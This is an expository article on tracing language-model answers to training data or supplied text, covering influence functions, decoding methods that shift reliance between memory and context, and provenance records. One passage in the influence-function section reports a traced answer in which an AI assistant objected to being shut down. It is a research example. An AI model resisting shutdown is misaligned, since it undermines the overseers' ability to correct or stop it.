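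The gradient on the right measures how the error on $z$ changes with each weight. Training on $z$ moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the curvature of the total training error. In directions where the curvature is high, moving the weights would raise that error sharply, so multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the movement. The gradient on the left then converts this movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

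If a model has a single weight, and the gradient of the answer is 2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient of the document is −3, then the influence is $-2 \times \tfrac14 \times (-3) = 1.5$. Removing the document from a training set of 1,000 would lower the answer's log-probability by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

This derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which rarely happens with neural networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that the formula poorly matches the results of actual retraining. For a modern network, it instead estimates the effect of a small further adjustment near the final weights, so it would probably miss any large reorganisation that a document caused earlier in training.

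Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, considered only the feed-forward layers, and searched only part of the training data. Some documents had much more influence than others, but no small group of documents accounted for a typical answer.

Larger models also drew on documents with less obvious connections to the answer. In one of the traced answers, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 documents shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top document was one that a text search would not have found, a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal parts from its crew.

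The method also assigned a document significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. By this measure, "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" would have almost no influence on an answer about where Curie was born, even though it states the fact.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether training had converged. The more basic problem, they say, is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

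### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Even an accurate influence score may not lead to a document that a reader would accept as a source. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces an influence method called TrackStar and applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data. For about 5,400 facts, the paper compares TrackStar's top ten passages with BM25's.

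Keyword search (BM25) was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. It ranked them higher and had at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. When the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

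In one case, the model correctly supplied "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died. The passage TrackStar ranked highest was about a different person, the California political scientist Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name. If so, this passage and others like it contributed to the answer but can't be cited as evidence for it. Corroborative and contributive attribution lead to different documents here, and the influential one is useful mainly as a warning that the model may have guessed.

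As models grew and trained on more text, the gap narrowed, and influential passages stated the fact more often. Current models are much larger than the one in this study, so they may depend less on this kind of guess, though Chang and colleagues still found a gap at 8 billion parameters.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

The usual test is again the linear datamodeling score, but here researchers retrain the model on random subsets of its training data instead of deleting passages from its prompt. A score of 1 means that the attribution method ranked the resulting changes in the model's output perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

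*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score by replacing the approximations with an exact calculation. The method works backwards through every step of training to compute how the final result would respond to a small change in the weight given to each training example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) needs less computation because it stores a compressed gradient for each training example and reuses these gradients for every new question.

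| Method | Model and training data | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma 2B, fine-tuning data | 0.97 | 3–5 times the cost of training, for each answer |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | 0.39 | 20 hours for 487 queries |
| LoRIF, large index | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | 0.34 | 511 GiB of storage, 287 seconds for 487 queries |
| LoRIF, small index | GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | 0.21 | 17 GiB of storage, 26 seconds for 487 queries |

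The MAGIC figure is for removing 1% of the examples, and it falls when the researchers remove more. On the same task, the older methods did no better than random guessing. But Ilyas and Engstrom got this result on fine-tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining. Tracing one answer through the pretraining of a large model would take several times as much computation as the pretraining itself.

A single backward pass can handle a weighted combination of many answers. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use this to estimate the scores for a large set of answers with fewer passes. They report better results than existing methods on the same budget, but their language model had only 92 million parameters.

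Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters, again using fine-tuning data, in this case 3.8 million examples. Retraining a model of that size was impractical, so they measured the effect of one more training step, as Chang and colleagues had done. They left tests on full pretraining data to future work.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, tested a method for tracing answers to pretraining examples on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. They divide the training examples into up to 1,000 overlapping groups. For each group, they train a small adjustment to the model's activations that improves its predictions of that group's text. To trace an answer, they apply each adjustment, record how the answer's probability changes, and solve for a small set of examples that would explain all the changes. They report higher scores than the strongest existing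 methods, at more than 12 times the speed.

The last step works only if a few examples account for most of the influence on an answer. Dagli and colleagues found such concentration in their data, and their calculations allow for about 50 such examples. That result is hard to reconcile with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influence is spread over many documents. The method may work better for an unusual fact than for a general habit of speech.

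### Facts that many documents repeat

A well-known fact can appear in thousands of training documents, and until recently it was unclear how much this repetition hurt attribution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a function with a made-up name always returns a certain value. They stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents and checked how many of these documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

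An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Adding documents that resembled the question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's result almost to zero. Keyword search worked well in all these cases because the made-up names were easy to match.

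Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score documents. The usual measure of prediction error, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When $p$ is 0.99, the factor $1-p$ is 0.01, so the words that state a fact the model knows well contribute almost nothing to the score, and irrelevant words in the same document outweigh them. Switching to the log-odds version and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. With these changes, three methods found nearly all the sources for the invented functions.

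The change of measure also helped on an older set of real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest with the new measure and retrained the model, the model's accuracy on those facts dropped by 40%, compared with 8% when they used the original TRAK. So some of the earlier pessimism about influence functions was due to fixable choices.

If 1,000 training documents state a fact, removing any one of them has almost no effect on whether the model remembers it, but removing them all might erase the fact. Better scoring can't remove this difficulty, which also affects copies of a fact in supplied text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group.

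The linear datamodeling score hardly tests this case, because removing a random 1% of the training data would delete only about ten of the 1,000 documents. MAGIC's near-perfect score shows that it can predict the effect of small random deletions, but not that it can identify everything a well-known fact depends on.

Some statements have no source document because the model generalises from many texts. GPT-4o's remark that having two engines makes the 717 a twinjet probably reflects many uses of the word "twinjet". A 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues, discussed by Matlin and colleagues, shows how widely such an influence can spread. Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the training documents behind a small model's toxic language. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at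 predicting ordinary text. Suppressing selected tokens during training worked much better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. A model's behaviour may thus come from many phrases scattered through documents that are mostly about something else.

### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can try to store sources in the model along with the facts, instead of reconstructing them afterwards. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), by Khalifa and colleagues, describes a two-stage method. In pretraining, every document carries a unique identifier. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples to give an answer with the identifier of the document that contains it. These examples cover only some of the documents, and the researchers test whether the model can also name the others, whose identifiers it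 saw only in pretraining. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes another attempt to have models cite training documents without a search.

Anyone with the training data can easily check an identifier from such a model by looking up the document and seeing whether it states the fact. But like a citation to a retrieved passage, a correct identifier shows only that the document supports the answer, not that it caused the model to give it. If 1,000 documents state the fact, all 1,000 identifiers are correct, and the model's choice among them might reveal very little about which documents caused the answer.

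### Nearest-neighbour language models

A nearest-neighbour language model keeps part of its knowledge outside the weights, in a store of text that it consults for every token. *Generalization through Memorization (2019)* introduced the design. A program runs a trained network over a collection of text and saves, for each position, the network's vector for the preceding words and the token that came next. When the model generates text, the program finds the saved vectors closest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. It then mixes this distribution with the network's own:

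$$p(y \mid x) = a\,p_{\text{retrieved}}(y \mid x) + (1-a)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

The developer sets the weight $a$. For any token, one can list the stored passages that contributed to the retrieved term and calculate that term's share of the token's probability, $a\,p_{\text{retrieved}}/p$. If $a$ is 0.25, and "Warsaw" has probability 0.9 in the retrieved distribution and 0.5 in the network's, the mixture gives it $0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6$. The retrieved term's share is $0.225/0.6$, or 37.5%, which is more than its 25% weight.

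The program could even give each token a definite source. Drawing a token from the mixture is equivalent to choosing the store with probability $a$ or the network with probability $1-a$, then drawing from the chosen distribution. If the program sampled this way and logged each choice, it would have an exact record of each token's source, which an ordinary model can't produce.

However, the record explains only the retrieved term, while the network's own term still combines memory with whatever is in the prompt. If the store contains the network's training text, the same passage may have contributed to both terms. Relying on the store alone would also bring a loss. The formula in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) implies that mixing makes the right token more likely only where the retrieved distribution gives it a higher probability than the network does.

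The record can also be misleading for longer phrases. If the store supplies "The Sun" and the network continues with "Also Rises", the log will list both the store and the network as sources, though the network might have produced the whole title after a different first word.

### What full access would solve

The most immediate obstacle is that most developers keep their training data private, so only they could trace remembered content to it. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. The provider could run the search and show users the matching pages, although Liu and colleagues note that this could expose copyrighted or personal material.

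Text search is the only one of these methods that already works at the scale of pretraining and answers within seconds. Ai2 runs it on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors. Influence methods need much more disk space. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes for 365 million passages, so an index of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes if each document took up as much space as a passage. LoRIF's compression could reduce that by a factor of up to 20, but someone would first have to compute a gradient for every document. For now, influence methods are practical for fine-tuning data and small models, where they can suggest documents worth inspecting.

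With full access and unlimited computing power, researchers could retrain a model without any chosen document or group of documents. If a rare fact appeared in only one document, retraining without it would establish what depends on that document. For a common fact, retraining would show that the model needed some of the documents containing it but no particular one, so the result would be correct but would not identify a specific document to cite.

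Chance also affects what a model learns. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the documents vary. If one model learns the 717's capacity and the other doesn't, the difference doesn't come from any document. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing every random choice, which lets them ask what one particular model would have learned from different data. Doing the same for a commercial model would require an exact record of its training run.

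Retraining also can't show whether the model used its memory for an answer when the prompt contains the fact, because a model retrained without that fact could still copy it from the prompt.

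## Whether a model can be made to answer only from supplied text

Tracing what a model remembers would matter less if developers could stop it from using its memory. If every statement in an answer came from the supplied text, a user could check the whole answer against a few documents, and nobody would need to search billions of training pages. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that strengthening the text's influence is not enough, so they also weaken the parts of the network that recall facts.

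Other researchers think models should keep using what they remember, because it may be their only defence against a bad passage. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, train models to stick to what they know when a passage is misleading.

Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages. When a model repeats the altered fact from a passage, Huang's group counts the answer as a success, while Lin's group counts it as an error.

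### Six prompts

The simplest method is to tell the model to use only the supplied text. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested always gave the document's false name when told to use only the document. But each document was one sentence and each answer was one name, and longer answers are harder to control.

Tao and colleagues compared six prompts with CoPE, their measure of the percentage of an answer's sentences that the context supports. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.2 90B with 50 context sentences in English. (The paper gives the last two rows the same label, but the first of them is evidently plain step-by-step reasoning.)

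| Prompt | What it asks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tell me about the topic "with this information" | 70.5 |
| Strict | Use only the provided contexts and add nothing | 75.9 |
| Balanced | Draw fairly on every part of the contexts | 61.5 |
| Combined | The strict and balanced instructions together | 78.7 |
| Step by step | Reason through the contexts, then answer | 73.1 |
| Step by step, combined | Both of the above | 75.1 |

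The strict instruction lowered the share of sentences with no support in the context from about 30% to 24%, and the combined prompt, the best of the six, lowered it to 21%. Some of these unsupported sentences may not have come from memory.

When prompted to reason step by step, the model gave much shorter answers, because its reasoning used up part of the length limit, and the answers included less of the context than with any other kind of prompt. The score doesn't measure length or coverage, so a model could score 100 by copying one sentence and stopping. A high score means little unless the answer also covers the material.

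The combined instructions also raised the supported share in summaries, from 83.2% to 90.5% for meeting transcripts and from 77.4% to 83.1% for collections of tweets. Repeating the passage is a less dependable way to get a model to use it, since Sun and colleagues found that repetition helps some tasks and harms others.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared the effects of the instruction and the passage by replacing one part of the prompt at a time, using six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Swapping the passage for an unrelated one lowered the log-probability of the model's answer about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction to use the passage. The instruction mattered more when the passage contradicted the model's memory, where reversing it changed the odds between the passage's answer and the remembered one by a factor of at least four in every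 model.

A stricter instruction, to follow the passage even when it contradicts what the model knows, raised the average score on NQ-Swap from 56.9 to 60.3. Instructions help, but models still give many answers from memory.

### Context-aware decoding

Instead of asking the model to ignore its memory, a program can try to subtract that memory from each prediction. Shi and colleagues introduced this method as context-aware decoding. At every step, the program runs the model once with the supplied text and once without it. Let $p_c(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ be the two probabilities of a token $y$. The ratio $p_c(y)/p_0(y)$ is above 1 if the text makes the token more likely, and its logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information between the text and the token. The method multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power $a$ that the developer chooses:

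$$\tilde p(y) \propto p_c(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{a}$$

Taking logarithms gives $(1+a)\log p_c(y) - a\log p_0(y)$. A token's log-probability is its logit, the raw score from the network, minus a constant that is the same for every token in that run. Such constants have no effect once the program turns the scores back into probabilities, so it can work with the logits $z_c$ and $z_0$ directly:

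$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\,z_c(y) - a\,z_0(y)$$

Setting $a$ to 0 gives ordinary generation. Here is an example with $a = 0.5$.

| Candidate | Logit with text | Logit without text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text's answer | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| The remembered answer | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25 |

The remembered answer scores higher in ordinary generation, 2.5 to 2.0, but the new scores put the text's answer ahead, 3.0 to 2.25. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the text's answer would rise from 38% to 68%. Any value of $a$ above 0.2 would reverse the order.

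The gains in 2023 were large for models without instruction training. With $a = 1$, the accuracy of LLaMA 30B on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The accuracy of FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell by three points.

Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in newer models. On average, context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage was false and lowered them by 2.1 points when it was true. With true passages, the models got wrong 7.1% of the questions they had answered correctly without context-aware decoding.

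### When the text and memory agree

Context-aware decoding penalises every token that the model would have predicted without the text, even if the text supports that token. Suppose the text and the model's memory both support "1960", which has a logit of 3.0 with or without the text. A wrong answer has a logit of 2.0 with the text and −1.0 without it. With $a = 0.5$, "1960" scores 3.0, but the wrong answer scores 3.5 and is ranked higher.

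Lee and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B when the US hockey team won the Olympics and gave it a passage that mentions gold medals in 1960 and 1980. The model normally answered "1960", but with context-aware decoding it answered "not provided". When they asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, it gave the character's full name instead of the actor's.

Subtracting memory can also produce a different remembered answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding pushed that name down, and the model answered "Richard Harris", the first actor in the role. The excerpt that Tao and Agrawal print does not mention Harris, so his name very likely came from the weights.

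To avoid such damage, Tao and Agrawal's program chooses between the two runs for each token instead of always contrasting them. If the runs agree and the one without the text is confident, the program uses the run without the text. Otherwise it normally uses the run with the text, and it contrasts the two for only about 1–2% of tokens. This protects correct answers by relying more on memory, so it would not suit a developer who wants to keep memory out of the answer.

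Lee and colleagues use two contrasts, one against an unrelated passage and one against the opposite instruction, and give each its own strength. This kept most of the gain on false passages (7.2 points) and raised scores slightly on true ones, but generation took about three times as long. They also tested passages that did not contain the answer and told the models to reply "unknown" in that case. The models gave that reply 44.1% of the time normally and 50.0% with the new method, so even with the new method they answered half of the questions that the passage could not settle. Some of those answers may have been misreadings of the passage, but the result is still evidence against the idea that decoding can confine a model to its text.

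All of these methods need the model's scores for the next token, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Turning reliance up or down

A developer may trust the documents in one application and distrust them in another. *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CK-PLUG, a method with a single setting, $\alpha$, that shifts a model toward the supplied text or toward its remembered knowledge. CK-PLUG also runs the model with and without the text.

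1. For each run, the program calculates the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is low when the model is confident in one token and high when it is unsure.
2. It subtracts the entropy with the text from the entropy without it. Bi and colleagues call the result the confidence gain. If it is positive, the text has made the model more confident, and the program leaves the prediction alone.
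3. If the result is negative, the program treats the token as a possible conflict and rescores the leading candidates:

$$\text{score}(y) = \alpha\log p_0(y) + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{p_c(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The effect of $\alpha$ is easier to see after rearranging this as $(1-\alpha)\log p_c(y) + (2\alpha-1)\log p_0(y)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the second term vanishes, and the candidates keep their ordinary order. Below 0.5 the program subtracts the prediction made without the text, and $\alpha = 0.4$ ranks the candidates exactly as context-aware decoding does with $a = 0.5$. Above 0.5 the program adds that prediction, and at $\alpha = 1$ it uses only that prediction.

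The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on passages in which the original answer was replaced with a different one. The last column is Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio, the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of answers from memory or the passage.

| Setting | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the remembered answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
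| $\alpha = 0$ | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the ordinary ratio as 42.1%, the figure for $\alpha = 0.5$. The setting clearly works, but neither extreme excludes the other source. One reason is that CK-PLUG acts only when the text lowers the model's confidence. Bi and colleagues found that text that agrees with memory usually raises confidence, so CK-PLUG mostly does nothing in cases of knowledge overlap, where the source is hardest to identify.

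Rescoring every token works worse than rescoring only where a check finds a conflict. With $\alpha = 0$, only 53.8% of Llama's answers contained either the passage's answer or the remembered one without the check, compared with 82.4% with it. Even with the check, one answer printed in the paper for $\alpha = 0$ has "Dynastyczal" for "dynastic" and "Pragma" for "Prague". The model also learns spelling and grammar from training, so subtracting what it would have predicted without the passage probably removes some of that knowledge too.

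### Switching off feed-forward layers

Huang and colleagues change the network itself. They first looked for feed-forward layers that were unusually active when Llama 3 8B gave an answer that contradicted a document. For each layer, they measured the share of neurons with a positive activation and compared that share between answers that agreed with the document and answers that didn't. The largest differences were in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 32.

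Their method, ParamMute, multiplies the activations in the eight layers with the largest differences by a number between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the number was 0, which switches those layers off. The researchers then train the model further to give the right answer when it has the document, and to make that answer much more probable with the document than without it.

ParamMute was tested on questions for which the model kept giving the same wrong answer from memory and a genuine document contained the right one. Averaged over six question sets, the share of responses with the document's answer rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share with the remembered answer fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. On ConFiQA's simplest questions, the share with the remembered answer fell from 38.5% to 3.7%.

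Switching off layers accounts for only part of the improvement. The remembered share on the six sets was 7.0% with the extra training alone, less than a percentage point above the full ParamMute method, and 6.3% with only the layers switched off. An older method that only trains the model on altered passages did about as well as ParamMute on several sets.

The main side effect was that the model became worse at using the supplied text. Huang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more predictable. Without a document, switching off the layers raised perplexity from 28 to 262, as one would expect if the layers store facts. With the document in the prompt, it also rose, from 7.4 to 46.9, so the layers had evidently helped the model use the document as well as remember facts. The extra training brought perplexity with the document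 down to 1.6.

### Amplifying the passage

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, leave the stored facts alone and make the text's signal stronger. An attention head collects a vector from each token in the input, giving more weight to tokens that match what it is looking for. Their method keeps these weights but multiplies the vector from each context token by

$$\lambda = 1 + \gamma\ln(1+e^{s})$$

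where $s$ is the head's raw matching score for the token and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 0.04$, a token with a score of 5 gets a vector 20% larger, and a token with a score of −5 hardly changes.

Accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 60.6% to 64.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.1% to 77.5% for Llama 3 70B. These gains may be slightly overstated, since they are the best results from a search over $\gamma$ on the same test. The method needs only one run of the model, so it takes less compute than context-aware decoding, but it works only within a narrow range of $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.12$, accuracy fell well below the original levels, to 52.1% for the 8B model and 68.2% for the 70B model, and the researchers report that text quality deteriorates badly above 0.1.

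Scores on questions without useful context barely changed. TriviaQA accuracy, for example, went from 56.58% to 56.52%. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is harmless, but it also means that the method leaves the model's memory intact and only gives the supplied text more influence over the answer. Amplifying attention might even help recall sometimes, because memory heads also attend to words in the supplied text.

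### Training models to resist bad passages

Lin and colleagues start from the opposite problem, that supplied text can mislead a model. On one set of ConFiQA questions, a model answered 25.8% correctly with no passage and only 8.1% when given a misleading one.

The Knowledgeable-R1 method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The model first answers each question several times without the supplied passage and several times with it. The program then calculates how likely the model would be to give the first set of answers if it had the passage. Training raises this likelihood for correct answers, so the model learns to keep a correct remembered answer when a passage contradicts it.

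The method compares both kinds of answers in one pool. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer gets an advantage

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a passage is misleading, so that only one of four passage-based answers is correct, while three of four remembered answers are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the eight scores are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. Because most passages in training are helpful, remembered answers would usually score worse than passage-based ones, and the model would learn to stop giving them. To prevent this, the method multiplies the negative advantages of remembered answers by a number between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. It also compares passage-based answers separately with one another, which favours the passage when both sources are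 right.

Accuracy with the misleading passages rose to 37.3%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning that always included the passage. Lin and colleagues report no loss of accuracy when the passage was fully accurate. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to answer correctly despite some misleading passages without ignoring accurate ones, but only when it can answer from remembered knowledge.

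Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, take a middle position. Their system estimates how relevant a passage is, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided, then gives the model these estimates as extra input. The rate at which misleading passages overrode the model was 29.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary prompting. It is less clear what the consistency estimate measures, because the paper's formula compares the passage with the question, and a question usually doesn't state a fact that the passage could contradict.

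### What users want

Some of this disagreement is about what the user needs. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three instructions.

- *Context only*: the model must answer from the text and reply "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. This would suit someone checking compliance with a policy or writing about a fictional world.
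- *Context first*: the model should use the text, but may fall back on memory if nothing in the text is relevant.
- *Memory first*: the model should use its own knowledge unless it is unsure.

The right answer to a question can depend on whether the user wants the model to rely only on the supplied text or to put its remembered knowledge first. If a passage gives a false name for the nearest star to the Sun, the model should give that name to a user who wants answers only from the passage, and Proxima Centauri to a user who wants remembered knowledge first.

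The researchers tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with text that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or was irrelevant. A model passed a question only if it answered correctly in all nine combinations of instruction and kind of text, and no model passed more than half of the questions. This standard is severe, because a model that was right 90% of the time in each combination would pass only 39% of the questions if its errors were independent.

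Instructing a model to use only the supplied text improved accuracy by up to 23 percentage points when the text differed from the model's memory, but lowered it by up to 17 points when the right passage was present and agreed with that memory. The effect also depended on the model family. When the text and memory conflicted, the instruction raised Qwen's accuracy by nearly 20 points and lowered Llama's by up to 10. Developers can't assume that "use only the documents" will have the same effect on a different model.

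### What suppression leaves in place

A language model needs its weights even to read supplied text. It uses them to recognise that "the firm" and "the company" are the same business, to put a fact into new words, and to draw a conclusion from two sentences. Some of this is knowledge of language and some is knowledge of the world, and the line between them is often unclear. GPT-4o drew on both when it said that two engines make the Boeing 717 a twinjet. A ban on outside knowledge would have to let the model know what "twinjet" means, and most people would probably also let it connect the word to the plane's two engines.

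Memory may also influence which facts a model selects. Given 50 sentences about an airliner, a model can write an answer that the text fully supports and still choose the facts it has seen most often in descriptions of that plane. Such an answer would score 100 on CoPE.

Most of the gains above were measured on tests where the passage contradicts what the model remembers. A model that always follows an altered passage may still answer from memory when the passage is accurate, because the two then agree. The drop in the memorization ratio from 43.5% to 9.9% therefore does not mean that memory's contribution to ordinary answers fell by the same amount.

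ParamMute comes closest to showing that a model needs the supplied text. After the full treatment, the correct answer became so improbable without a document that its measured perplexity was infinite. But the extra training directly rewarded the model for making the answer less probable when no document was present. The model may have learned not to answer without a document but still be able to recall the fact when given one. Researchers could check this by giving it an unrelated document. If the remembered answers came back, the training would have suppressed the memory without removing it.

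The only sure way to keep a model's answer within the supplied text is to restrict what it can output. A system that can only mark a span of the passage, like the RoBERTa model that Longpre and colleagues tested, can't add words that aren't in the passage. But it also can't combine facts, explain them or point out that the passage is wrong, and its weights still determine which span it marks.

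## What a provenance record can say about a blended answer

A developer who can't keep a model's memory out of its answers can at least record how each answer came about. Most programs that call a model already log the prompt, the model's name and the reply. How much a reader can learn from this log about where a sentence came from depends on what they infer from it.

### One call in PROV terms

*PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard from W3C, the web standards body, for describing provenance, the history of how something was produced. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a paragraph. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to workflows run by AI agents, which earlier extensions did not cover.

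In the Boeing 717 example, the call to GPT-4o is an activity and the running model is an agent. The four supplied facts and the model's weights are entities that the call used, and the answer is an entity that it generated. A typical log identifies the weights only by a version name.

| Statement about the call | Can a log establish it? |
|---|---|
| The prompt contained these four facts | Yes |
| This version of the model ran | Yes, if the version name always refers to the same weights |
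| The call produced this text | Yes |
| The sentence about seats came from the fourth fact | No |
| The passenger figure came from training | No, but the log shows that the prompt didn't contain it |

In the W3C's PROV standard, "derivation" means that one thing came from another, which requires more than use. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint while making a painting but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another.

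The first version of OPM, an earlier model of provenance, let a program infer that one item was derived from another whenever a process used the first and generated the second. Moreau (2009), in *WasDerivedFrom Cannot be Inferred*, explains that this rule was wrong and that the next version allowed only the conclusion "MayHaveBeenDerivedFrom". Similarly, from the log of a model call, one can infer only that a sentence may have been derived from a document. A looser definition of influence wouldn't help, because the network computes each token from the whole prompt, so nearly every passage affects every sentence slightly.

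Attribution scores are a poor way to fill the gap in a provenance record. Most of the methods that Trinh and colleagues tested gave lower scores once a model had learned the material, so a system that records only high-scoring passages could omit the evidence a user needs. Probes require internal activations, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

### Recording every input

One approach is to log everything that went into the call, including the weights, and accept that the list doesn't show which input mattered.

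A provenance record is most useful when someone investigates an error, such as Perplexity's denial of Maduro's capture, because it can rule out a document that was never in the prompt. A complete record also allows later experiments. With the original prompt and the same model version, an investigator can change a number in the passages and rerun the call, as Abbas and colleagues did.

One experiment shows why the log should contain the whole prompt. The researchers at first changed numbers only in the body of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. After they changed the titles too and dropped questions that contained the number, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that seemed to come from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. A log with only document names and extracts could similarly lead an investigator to attribute a claim to memory when it came from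 the prompt.

The list of inputs is much less useful to someone checking one sentence, because it is the same for every sentence in the answer. Listing the weights is accurate but doesn't identify any document. Tracing a remembered fact to training documents requires data that isn't in the log.

A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate the record of what happened during a run from the record of which evidence supports which claim. When content may have flowed from a document to a claim but nobody has established that the document supports the claim, they record only a "candidate" link. They also found little reporting of logs protected against later changes. Such protection matters if a company's log is to serve as evidence in a dispute.

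### Checking support instead of cause

Another approach checks whether a document supports a statement, regardless of what caused the statement. PROV has no core relation that means "supports", so a developer has to add one.

A provenance record is most useful when a reader needs to verify a claim. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* opens with an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a nonexistent 90-day period for claiming a bereavement fare. The airline was held liable. The paper presents this as a reason to find out where a model's answers come from, but comparing the reply with the airline's policy would have caught the error whatever its origin.

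Knowing that a page supports an answer is less useful for predicting what the system will do next than knowing that the page caused the answer. Suppose an airline's policy allows 90 days, and a model recalls this from training and correctly cites the policy page. If the airline later shortens the period to 30 days, the model may go on answering "90 days", and the developer could not have foreseen this from the earlier record. A causal citation would be some evidence that the model's answer will change with the page.

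### Citations attached after the fact

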